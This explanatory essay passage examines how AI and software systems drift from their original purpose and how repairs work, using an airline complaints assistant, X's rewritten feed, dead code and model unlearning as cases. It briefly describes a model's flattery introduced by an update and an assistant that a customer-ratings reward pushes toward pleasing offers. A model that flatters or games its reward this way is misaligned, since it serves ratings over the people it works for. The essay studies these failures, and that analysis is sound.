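Neither duty applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 to those built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies first needed the technical standards that turn the law into working procedures. The first date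 covers uses such as those listed in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, including employment, education and law enforcement. An airline's complaints assistant probably falls outside all of them. However, since August 2025 most developers of general-purpose models have had a similar duty to document what a new model is designed to optimise for, and regulators can ask to see this documentation.

In the United States, makers of medical devices that use AI can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the changes they expect to make, how they will develop and test each one, and what the effects will be. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. In its final guidance of December 2024, the agency also asks makers to assess how the changes affect one another and what their combined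 effect is, a check missing from the voucher example. The plans are voluntary and cover only changes that somebody foresaw. For a change outside the plan, the maker has to decide whether it is significant enough to need a new application, which it can't do for a gradual shift that nobody has noticed.

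## Does rebuilding or replacing a system restore its purpose?

Records and tests need constant upkeep, so a company may prefer to start again. If the airline already replaces its assistant's model every few months, the drift might disappear with the old model, and nobody would have to trace it.

### The argument from frequent replacement

Replacing a model removes some of its quirks. Better models also need fewer hand-built parts, as OpenAI found with its rule about showing work. If the airline can cut its 39 instructions to ten with a new model, engineers have 29 fewer to explain.

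However, the airline replaces only the model and keeps the prompt, tools, ranking rules, stored memories, fine-tuning conversations and tests. OpenAI's goblin problem carried over to a later model through reused training data, and several trading agents drifted further after taking over the history of an agent that had already drifted. Old tests can preserve drift too. If the airline chooses between candidate models partly by customers' ratings, it may pick the one whose voucher offers please customers most.

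How much replacement helps depends on how much of the drift was in the model. Suppose the share of refund cases that end in a voucher rises by b percentage points between replacements, and each replacement leaves a fraction r of the accumulated rise in place. Just before each replacement, the total rise approaches

b / (1 − r)

With b = 4, drift levels off at 8 points when r = 0.5 and at 40 when r = 0.9. When r = 1, it never levels off. A real product would be less regular, but frequent replacement isn't enough if most of the drift is in the parts that stay.

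### X's new feed

In January 2026, the social network X published the code of a rewritten For You feed, the selection of posts that users see by default. The company said it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics" from the system (X, 2026). A hand-engineered feature is an input that a person designed, such as a score for an author's reputation, and a heuristic is a hand-written rule.

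In its documentation of the old design, X lists separate models for sorting users into communities, rating accounts' reputations, predicting which users will interact and detecting abuse, as well as two components marked "legacy". Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, worked backwards through about 615,000 lines of the old code, from the finished feed to the components that produced each part. One service merged about 35 sources of posts from accounts the user didn't follow. A model then predicted how likely the user was to like a post, reply to it or react in 13 other ways, and a weighted sum of these probabilities gave the post's score.

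The old code had grown as X added to it and removed little. The 2025 update added 65,319 lines and removed 3,195. It left in place three pipelines from 2023 that the feed no longer used, with references to 36 settings that no longer existed anywhere in the code. Some of these settings belonged to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. Bekavac and Mayer say they would have mistaken such leftovers for working parts if they had not checked which code the live feed could reach.

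The new design is simpler. One component fetches recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another, Phoenix, searches for similar posts from other accounts. Phoenix also ranks the posts, using a model adapted from the design of the language model Grok-1. The model predicts the user's reactions from their past likes, replies and other activity, and the system again adds up the weighted predictions.

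X kept the weights secret in January but published them in August, as Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, reports. Comparing them with the weights from 2023 and the settings in the old code shows how much carried over:

| Rule | Old feed | New feed |
|---|---|---|
| How the score is formed | Weighted sum of predicted reactions | Weighted sum of predicted reactions |
| Weight of a like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
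| Weight of a repost | 1 | 1 |
| Weight of a reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Multiplier for accounts the user doesn't follow | 0.75 (default) | 0.75 |
| Oldest post allowed | 48 hours | 48 hours |

Production settings could override the old weights and the multiplier, so they may not be the values X was using just before the rewrite. Still, engineers choosing every number from scratch would be unlikely to pick so many of the same ones.

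The form of the score also limits what new weights can change. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster* (2026) proves that a weighted sum is essentially the only kind of rule in which reactions trade off at a fixed rate. A given increase in the predicted chance of a reply used to be worth as much as an increase 27 times as large in the chance of a like, and is now worth ten times as much. Enough expected likes can still make up for having no expected replies. Requiring some sign of thoughtful engagement before counting likes would need a different formula.

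Hand-made preferences soon began to accumulate again. By May, X had added components that supplied followed topics and mutual-follow scores. *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that X changed the code in July to favour posts from mutual followers. The August code also contained SimClusters, the old system's method of sorting users into communities, and a boost for new authors. Some of these parts may have been running unpublished since January. The August release made the public code 10 to 15 times larger, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, but much of the increase came from publishing more of the system.

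X's documentation defines relevance by what users engage with, which was also the basis of the old score. The rewrite therefore changed the method of increasing engagement much more than it changed the goal. If engagement had been a poor measure of what X wanted the feed to do, the new design would have had the same problem.

### What the rewrite did to traceability

An engineer now has fewer parts to inspect, and fewer of them can interfere with one another. But a preference someone once wrote down as a number may now be spread across a model's weights. In 2023, anyone could read in the code that it multiplied the scores of authors with a paid checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025, the checkmark was an input to the ranking model, and Bekavac and Mayer couldn't tell whether it helped or hurt a post. So the preference was already harder to inspect before the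 rewrite. The new system still fetches authors' verification status, but X's documentation doesn't explain how the system uses it.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose the model gives a calm post a 10 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of a reply, and gives a provocative post 2 percent and 1.5 percent. Counting only these two reactions, the scores are:

| Version | Calm post | Provocative post | Ranked first |
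|---|---|---|---|
| Old weights | 0.185 | 0.213 | Provocative |
| New weights | 0.100 | 0.085 | Calm |
| New weights, after retraining | 0.100 | 0.110 | Provocative |

In the last row, retraining has raised the provocative post's predicted chance of a reply to 2 percent. Comparing the code would reveal the first reversal but not the second, because retraining changed no code. Engineers could find the second by running both models on the same posts, if they had kept the earlier model.

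Elon Musk, who owns X, called the January release a victory for transparency and said no other social media company did this. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) interviewed researchers who disagreed. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, said decisions were moving into neural networks that even X's engineers might not understand. The release also lacked training data and a trained model. PPC Land (2026) notes that the code arrived as a single commit with no history, so readers couldn't see how the design had developed or what X had rejected.

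Gregor Wiedemann of the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg makes a sharper criticism in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*. He argues that earlier code openly revealed a preference for Musk's posts and measurements favouring Republican posts over Democratic ones, and that such biases are now built into the model. He says the model has learned that attention makes a post interesting. Because populist and right-wing actors attract a lot of attention with insults, disinformation and emotional content, a political slant could arise without anyone programming it.

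The mechanism is plausible, but Wiedemann offers no measurements of the new feed. His account of the old code also needs qualifying. Bekavac and Mayer found a label for a post's political leaning in the 2025 version, but nothing in the released code used it for ranking, and according to an accompanying comment it was only for metrics. Wiedemann's broader point still holds, because reading the new code can't rule out a bias that the model learned from users' behaviour.

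X answered part of the criticism in August. Besides the weights, it released the code for training Phoenix and began testing a tool that shows users which labels may have limited their posts' reach. The company said it wanted people to be able to find out for themselves "why they see particular content", in a statement quoted in Social Media Today's *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (2026). Outsiders can now run a small version of the model, but it may rank posts differently from the full one. They also can't confirm that the published code is the code X uses. Musk promised in July to let third parties check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

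The August release also showed the value of recording the reason for a weight. The weight for reporting a post was −234, and people concluded that one report cancelled 468 likes. The next day, X's developers added an explanation to the code. The weights multiply predicted probabilities, and a report is on average over a thousand times less likely than a like, so a smaller weight would have had almost no effect. Without that explanation, a later engineer might have made the same mistake and reduced the weight.

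### Pruning and rewriting ordinary software

Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, and fair evidence suggests it can reduce complexity. Kim, Zimmermann and Nagappan (2012) studied the parts of Windows 7 that a dedicated team at Microsoft had refactored, and found significant reductions in dependencies between modules and in defects after release. They also surveyed 328 Microsoft engineers, nearly half of whom did not mention preserving the program's behaviour when they defined refactoring. A reorganisation can therefore change a system's behaviour without anyone regarding it as a change of behaviour.

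Companies can also remove dead code, which is code that no running feature uses anymore. *Dead Code Removal at Meta* (Shackleton et al., 2023) describes an automated system that had deleted more than 100 million lines. The system works because a program can check whether anything still uses a piece of code. The airline can't check an instruction in its assistant's prompt this way, because the model reads every instruction in every conversation, including those that no longer matter.

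Leaving dead code in place has its own risks. The trading firm Knight Capital stopped using a function called Power Peg in 2003 but kept its code. The function relied on a counter to stop sending orders once a customer's order was filled, and in 2005 engineers moved that counter elsewhere without retesting Power Peg. In 2012, the firm reused Power Peg's old on-switch for a new feature, but a technician failed to install the new code on one of eight servers. On that server, the switch started Power Peg, which kept sending orders after customers' orders had been filled. Knight lost more than \$460 million in about 45 minutes, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order. Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have prevented this, and a note explaining what the counter was for might have too.

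The opposite mistake is to delete something that looks useless but isn't. Suppose the airline assistant's prompt contains an odd instruction never to offer vouchers to customers who booked through one agency, perhaps because a contract prevents those customers from redeeming them. If such a customer turns up once in a thousand conversations, engineers who removed the instruction would need to watch about 3,000 conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing one case. A trial period is nearly useless for events that happen every few years, such as a pilots' strike. Replaying old conversations works better, as long as the airline has kept some from the last strike.

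A complete rewrite risks losing every such instruction at once. The programmer Joel Spolsky made this argument in a 2000 essay about Netscape, which had rewritten its web browser from scratch and gone almost three years without a major release. He wrote that the ugly parts of old code are often fixes for problems that took weeks to find. One company's delay is weak evidence about rewrites in general, and Netscape had other troubles. But practitioners seem to share some of his respect for old systems. Khadka and colleagues (2014) interviewed 26 practitioners and surveyed another 198, and found that they valued their legacy systems highly.

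None of this research measured whether a system served its original purpose better after a cleanup or a rewrite. Refactoring is supposed to preserve behaviour, so a perfect refactoring of the airline's assistant would preserve the preference for vouchers too. People rewriting the system could reconsider that preference, but they are likely to check the new system against the old one's output. They would then have to decide whether each difference is a new bug or an old fault that the rewrite has fixed.

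### Removing a trait from a model

When the unwanted trait is in a model's weights, the most dependable repair is to go back to a version saved before the trait appeared. That worked for GPT-4o because a single update had introduced its flattery. If the airline's drift took three years, going back would also undo three years of improvements, and repeating them with the same ratings reward could bring the vouchers back. The airline would also need to know when the drift began. If it had 16 saved versions and the voucher share had risen steadily, it could find the first version above a chosen limit in about four tests by testing the middle version and repeatedly halving the range.

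Another option is to remove the examples that teach the trait and retrain. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about dangerous biology out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models stayed ignorant of this material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of such text, far more than earlier safeguards had withstood. But the models could still use the information when someone put it in the prompt, so the assistant's memory or a retrieved document could reintroduce what the filter had removed.

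This result seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments, in which models still doubted the date after researchers deleted the obvious examples. The results may differ because the teams wanted to remove different things. Facts about a virus appear mostly in texts about viruses, whereas a disposition can affect the style of thousands of answers on other subjects. A preference for vouchers is probably more like a disposition, so replacing the examples with another model's answers might work better than filtering them.

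Unlearning is further training meant to remove something specific from a finished model. It takes much less compute than retraining, but what it removes often comes back. Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had unlearned a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. The models then recovered 88 percent of their original accuracy on the other facts, which were not in the retraining data, so the unlearning had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

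Ordinary maintenance can undo unlearning as well. Developers often quantise a model, or store its weights less precisely, to cut running costs. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang, Fali Wang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's general abilities. The models retained an average of 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but 83 percent after quantisation to four bits per weight. Unlearning had probably changed the weights so little that rounding erased many of the changes. An engineer who quantised the assistant to save money could therefore bring back a trait that a colleague had removed a year earlier, and a test run before the quantisation wouldn't show it.

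A more durable method adds a second step after unlearning. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a new or partly scrambled model to imitate an unlearned one. The student learned what the teacher still showed in its outputs but much less of what unlearning had only suppressed, so the forgotten material was harder to restore. This is consistent with the evidence that students inherit their teachers' traits, because those traits affected the teachers' answers. The method would therefore help the airline only after the preference for vouchers had disappeared from the assistant's replies. These unlearning studies mostly tested knowledge and skills, so a preference might return more easily or less easily than those do.

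### What to know before changing anything

The three kinds of repair need different knowledge:

| Repair | What someone must know first | What to do if nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Prune a part | Why someone added it, and whether that reason still holds | Replay old cases without it, including rare ones, then switch it off in a way that is easy to reverse |
| Retrain a model | Which data or reward taught the trait, and which saved version predates it | Compare saved versions and retrain small models on different parts of the data before retraining the full one |
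| Rebuild the system | What it is for, apart from the old system's scores, and which aim comes first when two conflict | Keep the old system running and settle these questions first |

The more harm a mistake could do, the more certain engineers should be before making a change. An engineer can delete an instruction about tone after a quick test and restore it the same afternoon if problems appear. An instruction that might reflect a legal duty should stay until a lawyer has looked at it, even if no test shows any effect. After retraining, engineers should repeat the tests whenever someone fine-tunes or quantises the model again.

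A rebuild requires the most knowledge because it affects everything at once. Someone should be able to give a current reason for keeping each dataset, test, weight and stored memory that the new system will reuse. Before switching over, the airline could run both assistants on the same complaints and have people who know the refund rules judge the cases where the answers differ, without telling these judges which assistant gave which answer.

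Sometimes the original purpose can't be recovered, or the people in charge disagree about it. The airline's managers would then have to decide what customers with cancelled flights should get, and record this as a new decision. Otherwise, whichever old data and scores the engineers happened to reuse will determine the rebuilt assistant's purpose.
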